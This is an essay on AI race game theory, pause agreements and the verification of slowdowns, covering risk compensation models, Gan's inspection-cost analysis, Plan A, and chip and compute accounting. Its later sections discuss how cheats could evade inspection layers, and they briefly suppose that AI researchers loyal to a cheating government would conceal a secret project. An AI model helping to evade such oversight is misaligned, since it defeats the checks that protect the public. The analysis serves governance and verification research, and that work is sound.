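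In a race, methods that make careful work quicker are therefore more likely to help than methods that let developers be careless with less risk. An automated audit saves a careful company time, while a monitor that catches a badly trained model's mistakes may lead a company to deploy that model. Many real methods probably do some of both.

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) study the trade-off more generally in a model that users can explore through a web app. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, introduces it by asking how the systems on the market could be as risky as ever a few years after researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and every company learns to use it.

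In the model, a company can get more performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance, so higher performance becomes less risky to attempt. Each company knows its rivals will respond by pursuing more performance, so it does the same, and this competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

The exception is when companies are already so close to the highest performance they can reach that going further would be prohibitively expensive. Safety improvements then lower the risk. Alignment research may therefore do the most good when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the limit. If they are somewhat careful, small improvements may only make them bolder, and only a large improvement is sure to lower the risk. As Modeling Cooperation acknowledges, a safety method might also help researchers raise the performance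 limit, and companies would then offset some of the safety gain by going further. RLHF could be an example if, as Habryka argued, it made chatbots more commercially useful as well as better behaved.

In this model, a safety improvement can leave everyone in more danger, but Modeling Cooperation thinks that is very unlikely in practice. For that to happen, the improvement would have to work at every level of performance, and the outcome of the race would have to follow a particular mathematical formula.

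In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that must decide whether to deploy a powerful technology before they have learned how to use it safely. If the states are holding back from the riskiest versions, making those versions safer can reduce the overall risk by less than expected, or even raise it. For example, a state might refuse to use a system with a 20% chance of causing a disaster but accept one with a 10% chance. If researchers cut the danger from 20% to 10%, the state would start using the system, and the actual risk would rise from zero to 10%.

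The disagreement is partly about how suddenly developers change their behaviour when safety improves. If they can adjust performance in small steps, a modest safety gain will usually produce a modest response, but if they face a yes-or-no decision, the same gain can lead them to do something they had been avoiding. A coordinated slowdown involves many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or let a model do AI research. Partial progress on alignment during a slowdown could therefore be more dangerous than no progress, unless the parties have agreed in advance how much progress is enough to proceed.

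### What rivals know about each other

Alignment research can also change what rivals know, because an inspector who studies an AI system's safety may learn how capable it is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this knowledge increases the risk of disaster. For the two bitter rivals, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each learns its own capability or both sides' capabilities.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a more hopeful result by adding luck. In their model, two states compete, and the better performer is more likely to win but can still lose. How much a small lead matters depends on what they call decisiveness. In a highly decisive race, the leader almost always wins, so each state has a strong reason to cut corners on safety for a slight advantage, whereas states in an indecisive race are more careful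 because cutting corners gains them little.

If openness about capabilities shows the states that they are far apart, the weaker one may give up and the stronger one can be careful, but if it shows that they are close, both cut corners on safety. On balance, openness reduces the danger unless the race is very decisive. In one illustration, it becomes the more dangerous option at a decisiveness of about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

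Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, everyone could see what it had achieved, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up.

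These cases fit the model only loosely. Building more missiles is not the same as cutting corners on safety, and a few chosen examples can't show how often openness helps. Even so, the cases suggest that those designing an inspection regime should be careful about what it reveals in a close race. Recursive self-improvement could make an AI race unusually decisive, because a developer with a small lead could use its better models to widen that lead.

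The model also implies that if the loser's AI system can cause a disaster too, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. The loser is more likely than the winner to have cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found the same pattern among human players.

### When holding back pays

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets developers respond to each other over time, unlike the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once one firm goes above it, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently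 end their profits.

If the risk above the threshold is low, both firms race. If it is high, both stay at the threshold without any government telling them to, because each would lose too much in a disaster. If the risk is moderate, either outcome is stable, much as in Carlsmith's stag hunt, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Two kinds of alignment progress have opposite effects in the model. If researchers make it less dangerous to go beyond the threshold, racing becomes more attractive. But if they make the threshold rise faster, a firm that waits for safety research can still grow quickly, so it loses less by waiting.

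A simplified case illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by about 20% a year, and that the risk of disaster is constant once they are above the threshold. If safety advances at half of the firms' top speed, both do better by keeping to the threshold than by racing forever if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year. If safety advances at 90% of their top speed, the risk only has to be above about 2% a year. These figures compare the firms' joint interests, and each firm may still be tempted to exceed the threshold. Fast alignment progress therefore makes restraint more attractive, but racing can remain a stable outcome even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can go.

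Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide a new model for some time before deploying it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is consistent with the warnings about openness in a close race, because Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that developers choose their precautions only once. Under that assumption, knowing that a rival is close can only affect how hard developers compete. When developers can respond to each other, openness also lets each hold back on the condition that the other does. This second effect is probably more important for a lasting agreement.

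*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a safety gain would remain when companies race. In its model, three companies race from AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Each company uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety. What it learns about safety reduces the danger from every later model.

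In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same pace. But they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Diminishing returns to computing power are probably part of the reason the offset is not larger, since a company in the model has to quadruple its computing power to double the pace of research.

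Companies respond similarly when they are required to do more safety work. If each must use 25% of its computing power for safety, all three take computing power away from customers and put as much as they can into capability research. The risk is still about 54%. Adding a common limit on capability research, set to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would reduce it to about 4%.

Better safety research only slightly weakens the case for such a limit in this scenario. Compared with racing, the common limit lowers the risk by about 69 percentage points before the 25% improvement and about 61 points after it. However, the limit is extremely strict. It leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research and stretches 18 months of progress to 69 months. If the companies can delay by no more than a year, the best common limit still leaves a 47% risk. All these figures depend on the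 assumed 75% and are not forecasts.

Gan's model also bears on Amodei's argument that gaining time is now worthwhile. If researchers learned nothing about safety while they waited, neither the racing companies nor a joint authority would slow down, because a delay would only prolong the danger from existing systems. As safety research becomes more productive, an extra month of delay first becomes more valuable, then less valuable because less danger is left to remove. This fits the earlier argument that a slowdown is most valuable at an intermediate stage of alignment research. In Gan's main scenario, racing companies are still close to the point where another month of delay removes the most risk, while companies under the common limit are well past it.

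### What the models leave out

Most of these models count only what developers would lose in a disaster. A catastrophe would also harm billions of people who own no share in an AI company, so the pace that is best for developers is faster than the pace that is best for everyone. Modeling Cooperation points out that risk compensation becomes more of a problem when outsiders bear some of the harm and when regulation is lacking. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took these wider losses into account. Many people who run AI companies say they do care about these losses, and in the worst cases they would die too, so the models may overstate how reckless developers are.

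The simplest models also leave out the time and revenue that developers lose to safety work. A company that spends three months testing a model delays its release by three months, and a safer model may refuse tasks that customers would pay for. AI researchers call these losses a safety tax or an alignment tax. A new safety method with a high tax may slow its users down instead of letting them speed up, but rivals may then refuse to adopt it.

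*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the tax as part of a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. More capable systems may cost more to make safe. If that cost rises steeply enough with capability, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely, because performance grows faster than developers' ability to control it. If the cost rises slowly, cheaper computing power makes everyone safer. The tax can even be negative when customers will buy only safe products, as with driverless cars. Alignment researchers who lower the tax can therefore change whether the cheaper chips that developers will get anyway make a disaster more likely. This is more encouraging than the pace example, in which a safety improvement costs its user nothing and the user responds by going faster.

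Most of the models leave out regulation or treat it as a fixed rule. Real governments might loosen a limit as AI became safer, and developers would then speed up because of political decisions rather than competition. That need not be a mistake. Gan's common limit loosens from 0.06% to 0.22% of computing power when safety research improves, and the risk still falls slightly, from 5.8% to 4.9%. Under that limit, the companies speed up together and take the whole industry's risk into account, whereas in a race each speeds up partly to get ahead of the others.

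## A model of a pause agreement between two rivals

Since no authority can bind both the United States and China, an agreement between them lasts only as long as each prefers keeping it to breaking it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such an agreement might last if two countries stop improving AI capability but continue safety research. In the main example, it can hold for about a year and a half. Better safety research can extend the agreement by months or end it almost immediately, depending on whether the research also makes racing safer.

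### How a follower catches up

In Gan's model of competing companies, the race takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. This model keeps that race and adds a second country, six months behind the leader. The second country advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the second country's progress at the start.

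If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it catches up and must cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Gan chose these figures to match estimates by the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The 81% is derived from those estimates rather than measured.

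The leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead. In Gan's simulation, a one-year pause by the leader alone cuts the risk of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as much as if both countries paused for that year (27%). A joint pause can last longer, which reduces the risk to 7% after two years and 2.3% after three.

These figures assume that the first country to finish the race also ends the danger from the other's systems, for example by defending the world against them. If it can't, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% risk.

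### Four payoffs and the price of inspection

Gan uses a simple game to examine whether the countries would keep such an agreement. Each country either pauses or advances. A country values survival at 1 and sole control of the most advanced AI at another 4. If neither wins outright, they split that control equally. A country's payoff is the value it would get, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, minus the cost of advancing or pausing.

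| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Its rival breaks out and leaves it behind | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a country that had agreed to hold back. In this model, a country gains more from a breakout than from cooperating, and more from racing than from being left behind. Without inspection, both countries therefore race and each gets a payoff of 1.0, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

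Inspection can make cooperation worthwhile. If inspectors discover a breakout early enough, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the other country gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. The response window is the time that country has to respond before it loses its position.

If inspectors detect a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month and the window lasts *w* months, the cheat escapes detection with probability e^(−*mw*). Its expected payoff is then 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*), where 2.2 is the difference in payoff between a successful breakout and a race. The payoff from cooperating is 1.5 higher than from a race. Cheating therefore has no advantage if e^(−*mw*) is at most 1.5/2.2, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number the breakout temptation.

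In Gan's example, inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27 for every unit of *m*, the monthly rate of findings. Cooperation yields a payoff 1.5 higher than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, a breakout would go undetected for 18 months on average. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum rate gives a critical response window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the inspection needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

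This low standard of inspection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats still has a 68% chance of success. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time would need about 0.19 findings a month even with a 12-month window, which is more than three times what either country would pay for. Cautious governments might therefore reject an agreement that works in the model.

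### Why the agreement runs out of time

At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up, which gives the leader ample time to respond. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, and because of diminishing returns, the research speed it supports doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power and closes the same gap sooner.

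Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year of pausing, 7.10 months after 18 months and 5.74 months after two years. It drops below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 18, cooperation is worth 1.04 to each country after the cost of inspection, slightly more than a race. At month 24, cooperation would be worth 0.70, so both countries would rather race, even though neither has cheated and the leader's visible lead has not shrunk.

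The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on some of the assumptions. It would be month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months, and month 14.8 if the leader needed a month to restart its programme after discovering a breakout. Lengthening the whole race from 18 months to 36 would hardly change the date.

For researchers who work on verification, the most important factor is the price of inspection. If they halve it, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, the 36-month pause is so close to its scheduled end that a country that cheated couldn't catch up before the leader restarted. If inspection costs twice as much as Gan assumes, the countries never reach an agreement.

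Low inspection costs matter even more between close rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months if it cheated at the start of the pause. No agreement is then possible at the baseline inspection cost, but one could begin at half that cost. If two countries have equal capability, a cheat moves ahead immediately, so an agreement depends on how large a lead the cheat needs before it can do anything decisive. If it needs 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation can't begin.

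### Safety research that helps only under the agreement

Gan also considers an agreement that commits both countries to the same amount of safety research, with inspectors checking compliance. Without this commitment, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. In the simulation, raising the follower to the leader's rate cuts the risk during a three-year pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about 32%.

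Gan applies that 32% cut to the game's 10% risk from cooperation, lowering it to 6.8%. The payoff from cooperating rises from 2.5 to 2.6, while the other three payoffs stay the same. Breaking out is therefore less tempting, and both countries will pay more for inspection. The critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

Safety research lets the countries tolerate a shorter window because they have more to lose if the agreement fails, but the follower still catches up just as quickly. Cooperation would still last longer than in the original example as long as checking the safety research raised inspection costs by less than 27%.

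However, this result holds only if both countries match each other's safety research, inspectors verify it, and the research reduces risk only while the agreement lasts. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because countries keep what they have learned after an agreement ends, and in Gan's own model of the race, safety knowledge gained early makes every later system less dangerous.

### Safety research that also helps racers

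Suppose instead that the new safety knowledge also makes breakouts and races less dangerous. As an illustration that is not in Gan's paper, let the payoffs be 2.6 for cooperating, 3.5 for breaking out and 1.3 for racing. In Gan's formulas, these correspond to risks of about 7% when both countries pause, 14% when one breaks out and 30% when both race, all lower than before.

Cooperating is now better than it was, but racing has improved more, so the gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.3. The breakout temptation rises to ln(2.2/1.3), or 0.526, and neither country will pay for more than 1.3/27, or 0.048, findings a month. The critical window is therefore about 10.9 months. Gan's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 10.25 months at month 6. By interpolation, it reaches the critical window near month 4, and cooperation ends then.

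| Case | Cooperate | Break out | Race | Critical window (months) | Cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Safety research helps only under the agreement | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Inspection at half the cost | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Safety research also helps racers (illustration) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 10.9 | Near month 4 |

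The payoffs in the last row illustrate the direction of the effect, and other payoffs would give other dates. For example, if research cut all three of Gan's original risks by a third, the critical window would be about 13 months and the agreement could never begin. This is a form of risk compensation, in which two governments respond to a safer race by abandoning the agreement. They would then race at a risk of around 30%, whereas without the discovery they could have kept pausing at a risk of 10%.

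The effect of a new safety method therefore depends mainly on who can use it. A better training method would probably work just as well in a secret project as in an open one. Other safeguards require cooperation. For example, two countries could each let the other's AI systems monitor their own, but a country hiding its programme couldn't take part. Tests that take many months also favour cooperation, because a country in a hurry is likely to skip them.

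Another way to preserve the agreement would be to let the countries advance as safety improves, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In Gan's model, the countries stop completely, so safety progress brings them no new capability until the pause ends. If the limit on capability rose with safety, they would have more to lose by breaking the agreement.

### How dangerous the race looks

The game uses much lower risks than the simulation. Gan justifies this by treating the game's risks as those that governments perceive, so a false belief that racing has become safe would damage an agreement as much as real progress would. Gan also runs the game with the simulation's risks and gets surprising results.

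With the original 75% risk at full speed, a race between the two countries carries an 80% risk, so the leader would rather stay paused after a breakout than join it. With Gan's other values, restarting would regain a stake in control worth only 0.4, while the extra development alone would lower the leader's payoff by 0.6. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it, however good the inspectors are.

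Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. After 6.1 months, a country would be willing to race, so its threat to do so becomes believable. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4, so shared safety progress helps up to a point.

The early end probably comes from the same progress. By month 10.4 the race is less frightening than it was at the start, so the countries have less to gain by avoiding it. The follower would still need about nine months to catch up at that point, which would be plenty of time in the main example.

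Gan's other run starts from a 25% risk at full speed, which makes the risk of a race between the countries 28%. The threat to restart is believable from the first day. But the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only about three days at the baseline cost of inspection. Halving that cost extends it to month 5.3.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a different game. Two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they think losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the prize for winning, each is better off pausing whatever the other does. If they think it would be less bad, a joint pause may still be stable if they trust each other, but racing can be the only stable outcome when the two states are nearly level.

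Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings and opinion polls as evidence that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising, which they think would make a pause more likely. Alignment progress could make a pause less likely by lowering the 15% risk, since the states would then have to fear a catastrophe more to prefer a pause.

### Plan A

Gan presents the model as a test of Plan A, a detailed proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sets out the plan as a story about what the two governments should do, not as a forecast. In the story, they make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

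In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how the two sides would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move the traced chips to data centres that both countries can inspect. In the early 2030s they would raise their common limit on capability.

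During the pause, vast numbers of expert-level AI systems would work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitored them. The purpose of the pause is therefore to make progress on alignment, and that progress would allow the pause to end. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes an economy that keeps growing during the slowdown, roughly doubling every year.

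Gan's main example can support only pauses much shorter than five years. If its equations still held four years into a five-year pause, the follower would need only about two months to catch up. For the pause to hold at that point, inspection would have to cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

Plan A tries to slow secret projects by keeping new chips out of them. In Gan's model, the follower can secretly use its growing computing power until inspectors happen to find out. Under Plan A, a cheat would have to rely mainly on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed. Alexander reports an estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gaining a decisive advantage is harder than catching up with a paused leader, so the estimate doesn't contradict Gan's 12 months. But if inspectors could limit secret projects to a small, fixed stock of chips,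 the agreement should last much longer than in Gan's example.

Either government could still break the deal openly and use all of its chips at once. The AI Futures Project calls the computing power that builds up during an agreement "dry tinder", because it could fuel a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. It proposes mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement in which each country can destroy the other's AI data centres but would lose its own by doing so.

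A review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), doubts that either government would accept this. Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The reviewer also objects that Plan A has no agreed procedure for settling such disputes. In one episode of the scenario, Chinese regulators consider a new training method safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents have to bargain and threaten until one gives way. A Plan A author replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the current situation, and invited critics to propose something better. Alignment tests that both countries trusted could narrow some of these disputes, but the governments would still have to decide how much risk is worth taking.

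The reviewer also doubts that China would see a need for the deal, since it may not expect to fall behind. Plan A's author conceded that this would weaken China's reason to join, but thought it would strengthen America's. But Gan's results show that a smaller gap also leaves both countries less time to respond to cheating. Publishing all AI research, as Plan A requires, would make inspection easier but could narrow the gap further.

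A fixed restart date can conflict with a limit on risk. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers a regulator that promises both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to limit the delay. The regulator can guarantee both only if it knows the least progress that safety researchers will make in the time available. If governments fixed 2040 as the restart date and alignment research went badly, they would have to restart later than promised or exceed the risk ceiling.

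### Assumptions that could change the answer

Gan has no evidence for the values governments place on survival and control, and calls the monitoring cost illustrative too. Small changes in the stakes can matter a great deal. If the leader expected 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would end at month 10.8.

The breakout payoff is especially uncertain. Gan counts the leader's position as lost once the follower catches up. But in the simulation, a leader that waited out the full three years while the follower cheated would still finish the race first, at month 39.6. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower therefore has much less reason to cheat. A breakout is as tempting as Gan assumes only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because the follower can use it to gain a military or political advantage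 before the race ends.

The game has only two players, each acting as a single government, so it leaves out third countries and companies that might evade their own government's rules. It also treats each review of the agreement separately. Countries that expected to renew it many times might cooperate more readily, since they would lose the benefits of later renewals if they cheated. Gan also assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, but false alarms could make countries less willing to cooperate.

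Even if the two sides can keep an agreement, they may not reach one. Racing remains a stable outcome throughout, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

Finally, Gan counts the money and effort that inspection takes but not the secrets it might expose. Fear of exposing those secrets could lead a country to refuse inspectors even when inspection costs almost nothing. Researchers could therefore help an agreement last longer by finding inspection methods that reveal less about AI projects, even if those methods are no cheaper.

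## Design studies of how a slowdown could be checked

Inspectors can count chips, audit data centres and interview staff without knowing whether a developer's AI is aligned, so a first agreement to slow down would not have to wait for alignment research. But these checks measure a developer's use of computing power much better than the capability or safety of its models. To judge capability and safety, inspectors need tests and tools that alignment researchers are still working on. Inspectors will need these more as developers get more out of the same chips and hand more of their research to AI systems.

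Three studies set out most of the options. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to locate chips, check training runs and confirm test results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. Each layer could provide evidence even if the others failed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research. All three consider the hard case of a government with ample money and skilled staff trying to hide a violation. These are designs, and most of their technical parts have never been tested against anyone determined to cheat.

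### Counting chips and auditing data centres

Because few companies make advanced chips, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this at once if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

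A more technical version would have each chip report its own location. The chip exchanges signed messages with servers around the world, and the response times limit how far it can be from each server. Inspectors don't have to enter the building and may learn only the chip's general location, which would suit a country that fears exposing its secrets. But the signature depends on a private key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Manufacturers would probably have to make chips harder to tamper with before rival governments could rely on this.

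Smuggled and undeclared chips could defeat both methods. Export controls make the count easier because they concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips with this kind of check under Plan A, but that figure is a guess.

### Verifying training runs

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out how they are being used. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting for checking a ban on training runs above an agreed size. A data centre keeps a record of what its chips do, inspectors confirm as many entries as they can, and the operator then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

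A rough calculation, not taken from the studies, shows how demanding this is. Suppose training runs are limited to 10^26 operations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100. A run that reaches the limit then takes about 69 million chip-hours, which a data centre with 100,000 chips could supply in 29 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of the centre's activity, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which would need 19 months to complete the run. But developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Ten such data centres, each with 5% of its activity unaccounted for, could together complete the run in about two months.

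Inspectors could confirm an entry by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add three technical layers. Chips could log their own activity, devices on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with the declared work, and sensors could measure power use to estimate a site's total computing.

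Each layer has weaknesses. Chips that log their own activity offer the clearest view, but governments may not trust the supplier, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Cable devices and sensors could work with existing chips, but an operator might disguise a workload or prepare false code and data that pass the comparison. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect cheats could evade all three layers until researchers make substantial progress.

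A cruder method may be ready sooner. Operators could limit the data flowing in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. Answering customers' questions needs little outside traffic because the answers are only text, while training a large model across many groups requires the groups to exchange far more data. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not to any code. The limit would become less useful if developers found ways to train with less communication.

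All of these methods depend on computer security, not alignment, but alignment research does affect the rule that inspectors check. Scher and Thiergart write that an ideal agreement might allow only development that follows an internationally approved safety case. They studied limits on training runs instead, partly because AI safety was too poorly understood to work out the better rule. So if alignment research goes slowly, governments can still have an agreement, but it will have to rely on blunter limits that stop some safe projects and miss some dangerous ones.

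### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Baker and colleagues' other three layers rely on people. A secret AI project needs staff, and any of them might report it, reveal it in an interview or be noticed by a foreign intelligence agency. Governments have used all three methods for other purposes and could adopt them quickly.

Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. It also allows countries to demand short-notice inspections that the host country cannot refuse, although none has ever done so.

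A small and loyal team can defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many accomplices a project needs and how loyal they are, and that how well interviews work depends on how well the accomplices lie. Better lie detectors would help, but governments could abuse them, and scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff.

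Automating AI research may weaken these checks further. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, few enough for governments to keep track of. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project would still need computing power but hardly any people.

Whether AI systems would help a government cheat depends on how developers train them. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but might be as hard as the alignment problem for much more capable systems.

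Alignment progress could make verification harder. A government that intends to cheat would be best served by AI researchers aligned with its intentions, because these systems would not defect or sell information about the project. Training models to refuse to break agreements helps only if inspectors can confirm that every model capable of the work has been trained this way, including models in secret projects, which are the hardest to inspect.

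### Inspecting research

Even a perfect count of chips would not stop developers from finding better algorithms and data. Scher therefore asks how governments could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research, but does not take a position on which kinds they should ban.

Small experiments are the hardest to find. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. In total computation, that is around 10^21 operations, or a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

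Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them at scale. Inspectors could review the training code run on monitored clusters and look for relevant methods that nobody knew before the agreement. A secret laboratory could still invent such methods, but it could not use them on the world's largest clusters without risking discovery. Scher considers this code review one of the most valuable checks.

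Full-time auditors could monitor daily operations at companies that have declared their work, much as US regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could also register research plans in advance, or have several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. Signed statements would cost little and could start soon, but a competent cheat would evade them. Scher also expects the law itself to deter many people, and guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls that figure speculative.

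Secret data centres remain the most difficult problem, because cheats could use them to run both experiments and AI systems that do research. Officials could also use the checks to spy on political opponents or suppress legitimate research, and even well-meaning officials could draw the line between allowed and banned research badly.

The boundary between capability research and alignment research matters a great deal to alignment researchers. RLHF began as alignment work and then helped make ChatGPT a successful product. A ban on capability research might stop the next such method, while an exemption for alignment research would give companies a reason to relabel their capability work as alignment. Reviewers could draw the line more confidently if alignment researchers could say in advance which methods make models safer without making them much more capable.

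### Where compute limits fall short

Limits on the size of training runs work well only if developers need larger runs to build better models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, casts doubt on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (also highlighted in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above that size. An agreement that banned only such runs would have allowed most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier.

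A fixed limit on computing power also allows more capable models every year. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith uses, developers will need only an eighth as much after two years. In the earlier calculation, a forbidden run using 5,000 chips' worth of hidden activity took 19 months. Two years later, the same hidden activity could produce an equally capable model in about 72 days, and the run would be well below the limit.

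Better data accounts for much of this progress, and inspectors who count chips cannot see it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published methods and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computing power required in 2019 for the same result. The largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the relative contributions of data and models may be different at the frontier.

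Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Capping all the computing power a company uses for capability research would therefore slow progress more reliably than capping any one training run.

Governments could also limit capability itself. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. As Kaplan describes the plan, AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Companies would then have a commercial reason to fund alignment research, because faster alignment progress would directly allow faster capability progress.

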